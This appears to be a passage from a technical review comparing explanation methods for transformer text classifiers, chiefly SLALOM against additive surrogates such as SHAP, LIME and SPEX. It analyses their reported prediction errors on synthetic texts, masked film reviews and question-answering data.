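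The importances were less useful for Mamba, a language model that updates an internal state as it reads instead of using attention. On the annotated restaurant reviews, the values for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters ranked marked words above unmarked ones 62% of the time. The importances did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, the figures were 74% for the values and 71% for the importances. These figures measure agreement with annotators rather than fidelity, but they suggest that the importances have no clear meaning for a model without attention.

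### Extensions and later work

There is little later work on SLALOM itself, and independent tests of its fidelity are hard to find. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) takes a different approach to explaining language models with less compute. It keeps a linear surrogate but learns a single function that predicts the weights from the attention of individual heads, and reuses that function across texts instead of fitting new weights for each one. The surrogate's predictions are still sums, so interactions still limit their accuracy.

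Leemann and colleagues list another limitation, which is that SLALOM scores only single tokens, not phrases. In a school science-fair project, *Using Novel Phrase-Level Explanations in a Softmax-Linked Additive Explainability Model for Transformers*, Gupta tried to extend it to phrases and claims higher fidelity for them than for tokens. Gupta planned to split texts into phrases with standard software and combine the token scores within each phrase, for example by taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the importances.

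Combining scores in this way cannot improve the predictions if each phrase's value is the weighted average of its tokens' values, because the phrase model then gives exactly the same output as the token model whenever phrases are kept or removed whole. An improvement has to come from fitting new values and importances to the phrases, which Gupta also tried. "Never fails" could then have a positive value even if both words are negative alone. The limit on the range would still apply between phrases, and the result would depend on whether the software had grouped the interacting words into the same phrase.

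## How large the errors are

Leemann and colleagues measured errors on synthetic texts and on lightly edited reviews, while Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues used reviews with about half the words masked. The table gives the main results. Because the inputs and measures differ, comparing figures across rows is of little use.

| Test inputs | Classifiers | Measure | Additive surrogates | Best alternative in the test |
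|---|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic texts | GPT-2, DistilBERT and BERT with 1 to 12 layers | MSE of the log-odds | 0.20 to 0.51 (bag-of-tokens), 0.43 to 0.72 (position-aware) | 0.07 to 0.28 (SLALOM) |
| Real reviews with up to 10 tokens deleted | Small transformers trained on reviews | MSE of the predicted change | Close together, LRP lowest | Up to 70% below LRP (SLALOM-fidel) |
| Film reviews with about half the words masked | DistilBERT | R² | 0.59 to 0.84 | 0.71 to 1.00 (SPEX) |

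### New texts from the synthetic data

The cleanest comparison uses the ten-word vocabulary with known weights. Leemann and colleagues ran twelve trained networks on 10,000 new texts and fitted three surrogates to each network's log-odds. These are the mean squared errors:

| Classifier | Layers | Bag-of-tokens | Position-aware | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
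| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 2 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| BERT | 6 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

SLALOM has the lowest error in every case. Averaged over the twelve networks, the MSE is 0.33 for the bag-of-tokens surrogate and 0.18 for SLALOM, which correspond to typical errors of 0.58 and 0.42 log-odds. An error of 0.58 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.64, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97.

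These errors can be compared with the variance of the true log-odds. Averaged over all word occurrences, the word weights have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.373. Texts have 15 words on average, so the variance is 15 × 0.373, or about 5.6. The bag-of-tokens error is 4 to 9% of that variance, and the SLALOM error is 1 to 5%. A plain sum of word weights therefore describes a transformer fairly well on texts like those it was trained on, although it fails badly on "perfect perfect".

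These percentages are rough because the errors should be compared with the variance of each network's own outputs, which Leemann and colleagues do not report. If a network's log-odds vary less than the true ones, the surrogate misses a larger share of their variance than the percentages here indicate.

Two simple classifiers from earlier sections help to interpret errors of this size. The rescaled average multiplies the average word weight by 14.5, and its best bag-of-tokens surrogate has an MSE of about 0.2. The sum with a ceiling keeps the total between −2.5 and 2.5. If we treat the uncapped sum as normally distributed, the capped outputs have a variance of 3.1 and their best bag-of-tokens surrogate has an MSE of 0.27. This MSE is 5% of the variance of the true log-odds but 9% of the variance of the classifier's own outputs.

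Both figures are close to the errors measured for the shallower networks, so the bag-of-tokens error does not distinguish a network that averages from one that computes a capped sum. SLALOM's lower error does not distinguish them either. SLALOM would fit the averaging classifier exactly, but it might also fit the capped sum better than a bag-of-tokens surrogate does, because its output also levels off as strong words fill up a text. The errors of about 0.5 for the six-layer BERT and the twelve-layer DistilBERT are too large for either averaging or a capped sum alone to explain.

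SLALOM's advantage depends on the architecture. Its average error is 60% lower than the bag-of-tokens error for BERT and 49% lower for DistilBERT, but only 22% lower for GPT-2. In all four GPT-2 settings, the difference is less than 1.5 times the combined uncertainty that the paper reports. SLALOM's error is lower in all four, so it is probably somewhat better for GPT-2 too, but the evidence is much weaker than for the other two models.

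Word order may explain part of the error. SLALOM gives every ordering of a text the same score, so its MSE is an upper limit on the error that comes from ignoring order. For the one-layer BERT, that limit is 0.07, so at least 0.19 of the bag-of-tokens surrogate's MSE of 0.26 must come from how the network combines word counts. For the two-layer GPT-2, the limit is 0.22 out of 0.25, so nearly all of the error could come from order. This is plausible because GPT-2's causal mask treats early and late words differently, but confirming it would require shuffling the texts and rerunning the network.

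The average error over the three architectures also grows with depth, rising from 0.25 at one layer to 0.40 at twelve for the bag-of-tokens surrogate and from 0.12 to 0.22 for SLALOM. Deeper networks may combine words in more complicated ways, or their log-odds may simply be larger. The missing output variances would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why the position-aware surrogate does worse

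The position-aware surrogate has a higher error than the bag-of-tokens surrogate for all twelve networks, by 0.21 on average. It contains the bag-of-tokens surrogate as a special case, so ordinary least squares would have given it an equal or lower error on the texts used for fitting. Its error is probably higher because Leemann and colleagues applied a LASSO penalty of 0.01 to its 300 weights but not to the bag-of-tokens surrogate.

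One can estimate how much error the penalty adds. When a word fills a given slot in a share p of the texts, the penalty shrinks its weight there by about 0.01/p. This causes an error of that size in a share p of the texts, so it adds

p · (0.01/p)² = 0.0001/p

to the MSE. For "perfect" in the first slot, p is 0.05 and the addition is only 0.002. But there are 180 pairs of a slot and a non-neutral word, and rarer pairs add more each, up to the point where the weight reaches zero. If a classifier used exactly the true word weights, the additions would sum to about 0.36. If its weights were 30% smaller, as the best fit to the capped sum would have them, the total would be about 0.31.

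Both estimates exceed the measured gap for every network, the largest of which is 0.30. The penalty can therefore account for the whole gap, and position-specific weights may even have reduced the error by less than the penalty increased it. Leemann and colleagues do not state whether their loss was the full mean squared error or half of it, as assumed here. If it was the full error, the penalty would add about 0.13, still more than half of the average gap. The position-aware surrogate's high error is therefore not evidence that position is useless for predicting these networks' outputs.

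### Light deletions from real reviews

When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM-fidel, the version they fitted to inputs with only a few tokens deleted, had the lowest error. They report a 70% reduction in MSE relative to LRP, the next-best method, in the text but "up to 70%" in the plot's caption, so 70% is probably the largest gap rather than the typical one. Because MSE is squared, a 70% reduction lowers the root-mean-square error by about 45%.

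Leemann and colleagues suggest that the other methods, whose errors are similar, may have reached the limit of what a linear surrogate can achieve. The experiment does not show this, because none of those methods is designed to find the best linear fit to light deletions.

The test lacks a control: a bag-of-tokens surrogate fitted by least squares to the same copies as SLALOM-fidel, which would need no further runs of the classifier. This surrogate would probably do well. For a classifier that takes a plain average, the 5% shortfall calculated earlier for ten deletions from a 200-word review means a squared error of about 0.2% of the mean squared change. If the classifiers in this test behaved like plain averages, SLALOM could improve very little on a well-fitted sum. SLALOM's formula would matter more if a few tokens held most of the attention, because deleting one of them would substantially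 change the weights of all the others.

SLALOM-eff, the other version of SLALOM, is a partial control. It uses the same formula, but Leemann and colleagues fitted it to pairs of tokens. They call LRP the second-best method in a comparison that included SLALOM-eff, so SLALOM-eff apparently did no better than LRP. This suggests that SLALOM-fidel's advantage comes largely from the inputs used to fit it.

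The comparison also has no baseline surrogate that always predicts no change, so it does not show how much of the change each method explains.

SLALOM's advantage disappears in tests that use only the ranking of the tokens. The table gives the AOPC averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Lower values are better for insertion and higher values are better for deletion. The SLALOM rows use the published linearized score.

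| Method | Film reviews, insertion | Film reviews, deletion | Restaurant reviews, insertion | Restaurant reviews, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.029 | 0.801 |
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| LRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |
| Gradients | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.271 |

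(The caption of the table with the 0.032 tie labels it as deletion, but the text and the appendix make clear that it shows insertion.)

SLALOM-fidel and SHAP tie on film reviews, but SHAP does much better when the test deletes words from restaurant reviews. So the method with the lowest error for small random deletions is not always the best at finding the most important words. This may be because the test keeps removing the top-ranked words, which makes a review less and less like the lightly edited copies SLALOM-fidel was trained on.

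LIME's poor averages come mostly from GPT-2. Its insertion score on film reviews is 0.230 for GPT-2, but 0.024 for BERT and 0.027 for DistilBERT, which are slightly better than SHAP's scores for the same two models. The GPT-2 classifier was also weak, with 74% accuracy on 100 test reviews, compared with 90% for BERT and 88% for DistilBERT.

### Reviews with half the words masked

Additive surrogates have much larger errors when the test masks half the words. Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment. They replaced masked words with the unknown-word token. The figures below are R² under uniform masking.

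The table includes Banzhaf values, another additive surrogate. A word's Banzhaf value is the change in the output when the word is unmasked, averaged over all ways of masking the other words. Under uniform masking, these values are also the weights of the best additive fit.

| Words in the review | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
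| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 | 0.87 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 | 0.82 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | 0.76 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 | 0.73 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |

The R² values in the Banzhaf column should be close to the highest any additive surrogate can reach. Each review has 16,000 to 43,000 masks, so the fitting error is small. For a surrogate with 1,500 weights and 43,000 masks, for example, it should lower R² by only about 0.01. The best additive surrogate therefore misses about 16% of the variance in the shortest reviews and about 40% in the longest. LIME's emphasis on lightly masked copies barely lowers its R² here.

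SHAP's R² is below zero from 32 words on. Where it is −6.77, the squared error is nearly eight times the variance of the outputs.

SPEX, which adds interaction terms, improves most on the additive surrogates for reviews of medium length. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, it lowers the unexplained share of variance from 32% to 7%. A regression surrogate with a term for every pair of words does nearly as well on these reviews, leaving 10% unexplained (R² = 0.90). For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX lowers the unexplained share only from 38% to 24%.

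Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20% for large inputs. This figure appears to be relative, since SPEX's R² for reviews of 512 words or more is about 1.2 times the additive model's, a difference of 0.12. For medium-length reviews, the difference is as large as 0.25.

The figures for the two longest groups may be misleading because DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens. The software probably cut these reviews short, so the figures probably describe only the first few hundred words of each review. This may be why they differ so little from the figures for 256 to 511 words.

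Averaging in the attention heads does not explain why R² falls with length. Suppose a classifier took a plain average of its visible words, and masking removed words completely. In a 200-word review, a random mask would leave 100 words visible, give or take 7, so the average's divisor would vary by about 7%. An additive surrogate would still reach an R² of about 0.995. The surrogate's lower R² on DistilBERT must come from something else that DistilBERT learned.

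Saturation is one possible explanation. A classifier could add up word weights but return only one of two values, depending on whether the total is positive or negative. If many words contribute and masked copies fall equally often on either side of zero, the total is roughly normal and the best additive surrogate has an R² of 2/π, or about 0.64. This is close to the measured values for all reviews of 32 words or more. DistilBERT's logit can take many values, but a steep S-shaped response to the total would have a similar effect.

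One could test this by passing the additive surrogate's sum through a fitted S-shaped curve, which adds only a few parameters. If R² rose from 0.62 to nearly 1, most of the apparent interaction would come from a single curve that applies to all words alike. If R² barely changed, specific combinations such as "never fails" would better explain the interaction.

### What happens with fewer masks

Butler and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same DistilBERT on reviews of 256 to 512 words, using roughly 5,000 to 20,000 masks for a 300-word review. The R² of LASSO, their additive surrogate, probably leveled off near the 0.62 that Kang and colleagues found, since the model and texts were similar. ProxySPEX outperformed LASSO even with the fewest masks, and its lead grew with more masks.

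SPEX became competitive with LASSO only towards the upper end of this range. A surrogate with interaction terms can therefore be less accurate than a purely additive one when it has too few masks to find the right terms. Anyone limited to a few thousand runs of the classifier should compare both kinds of surrogate on masks not used for fitting.

Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than the additive surrogate. Only one of the datasets, a set of film reviews, is a text classification task. Two others involve generated answers and the fourth involves matching images to captions, so the average is weak evidence about text classifiers.

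The surrogates with lower error were also better at choosing which words to remove. Butler and colleagues had each surrogate select the set of words whose removal it predicted would change the output most, then measured the actual change. On the film reviews, removing the sets chosen by SPEX and ProxySPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by LASSO. An additive surrogate such as LASSO can only pick the words with the largest individual weights, so it may choose two words that duplicate each other's effect or miss a pair that matters only together.

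### Generated answers

Additive surrogates do worse on question answering, but the results are not comparable with those for classifiers. Kang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the probability of its original answer after masking. They could not measure log-odds between two classes because the task has no such classes.

On DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, the additive model's R² ranged from 0.29 to 0.48, depending on length, and SPEX's ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several Wikipedia articles and the masks hide whole sentences, the additive model's R² ranged from 0.38 to 0.53 and SPEX's from 0.57 to 0.87.

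Low values make sense for these tasks because an answer may need facts from two sentences. Hiding either sentence can then make the answer improbable, which is the "both needed" pattern that no sum can reproduce. A film review, by contrast, usually contains many separate signs of the verdict. But the gap cannot show how much the task alone contributes, because the model and the measured output also differ from those in the sentiment experiment, as do the masked units for HotpotQA.

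These papers report fewer results for larger classifiers. The review classifiers that Leemann and colleagues trained for their main comparisons had between 31 and 124 million parameters. They also prompted two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to label reviews as 0 or 1, and used 500 queries to fit SLALOM to them. They show the words that SLALOM highlighted but no prediction errors, and warn that there can be no guarantees for a model whose structure they do not know.

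### SLALOM on half-masked reviews

None of the three papers tests SLALOM and SPEX on the same inputs, so their measurements don't show which comes closer to a given classifier. When all words have similar importances, SLALOM's divisor barely changes from one random mask to the next, as in the calculation for a plain average, so its predictions are almost the same as those of a sum. In that case, SLALOM would probably have an R² near 0.6 on the long film reviews, like LIME and Banzhaf values.

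SLALOM could do much better than an additive model only if a handful of words held most of the attention. If one word in a review has as much weight as all the others combined, hiding it roughly doubles the influence of every other word. Unlike an additive model, SLALOM can represent this interaction. Fitting SLALOM to the masked copies that Kang and colleagues used, with a value and an importance for the placeholder, would show how common such reviews are.
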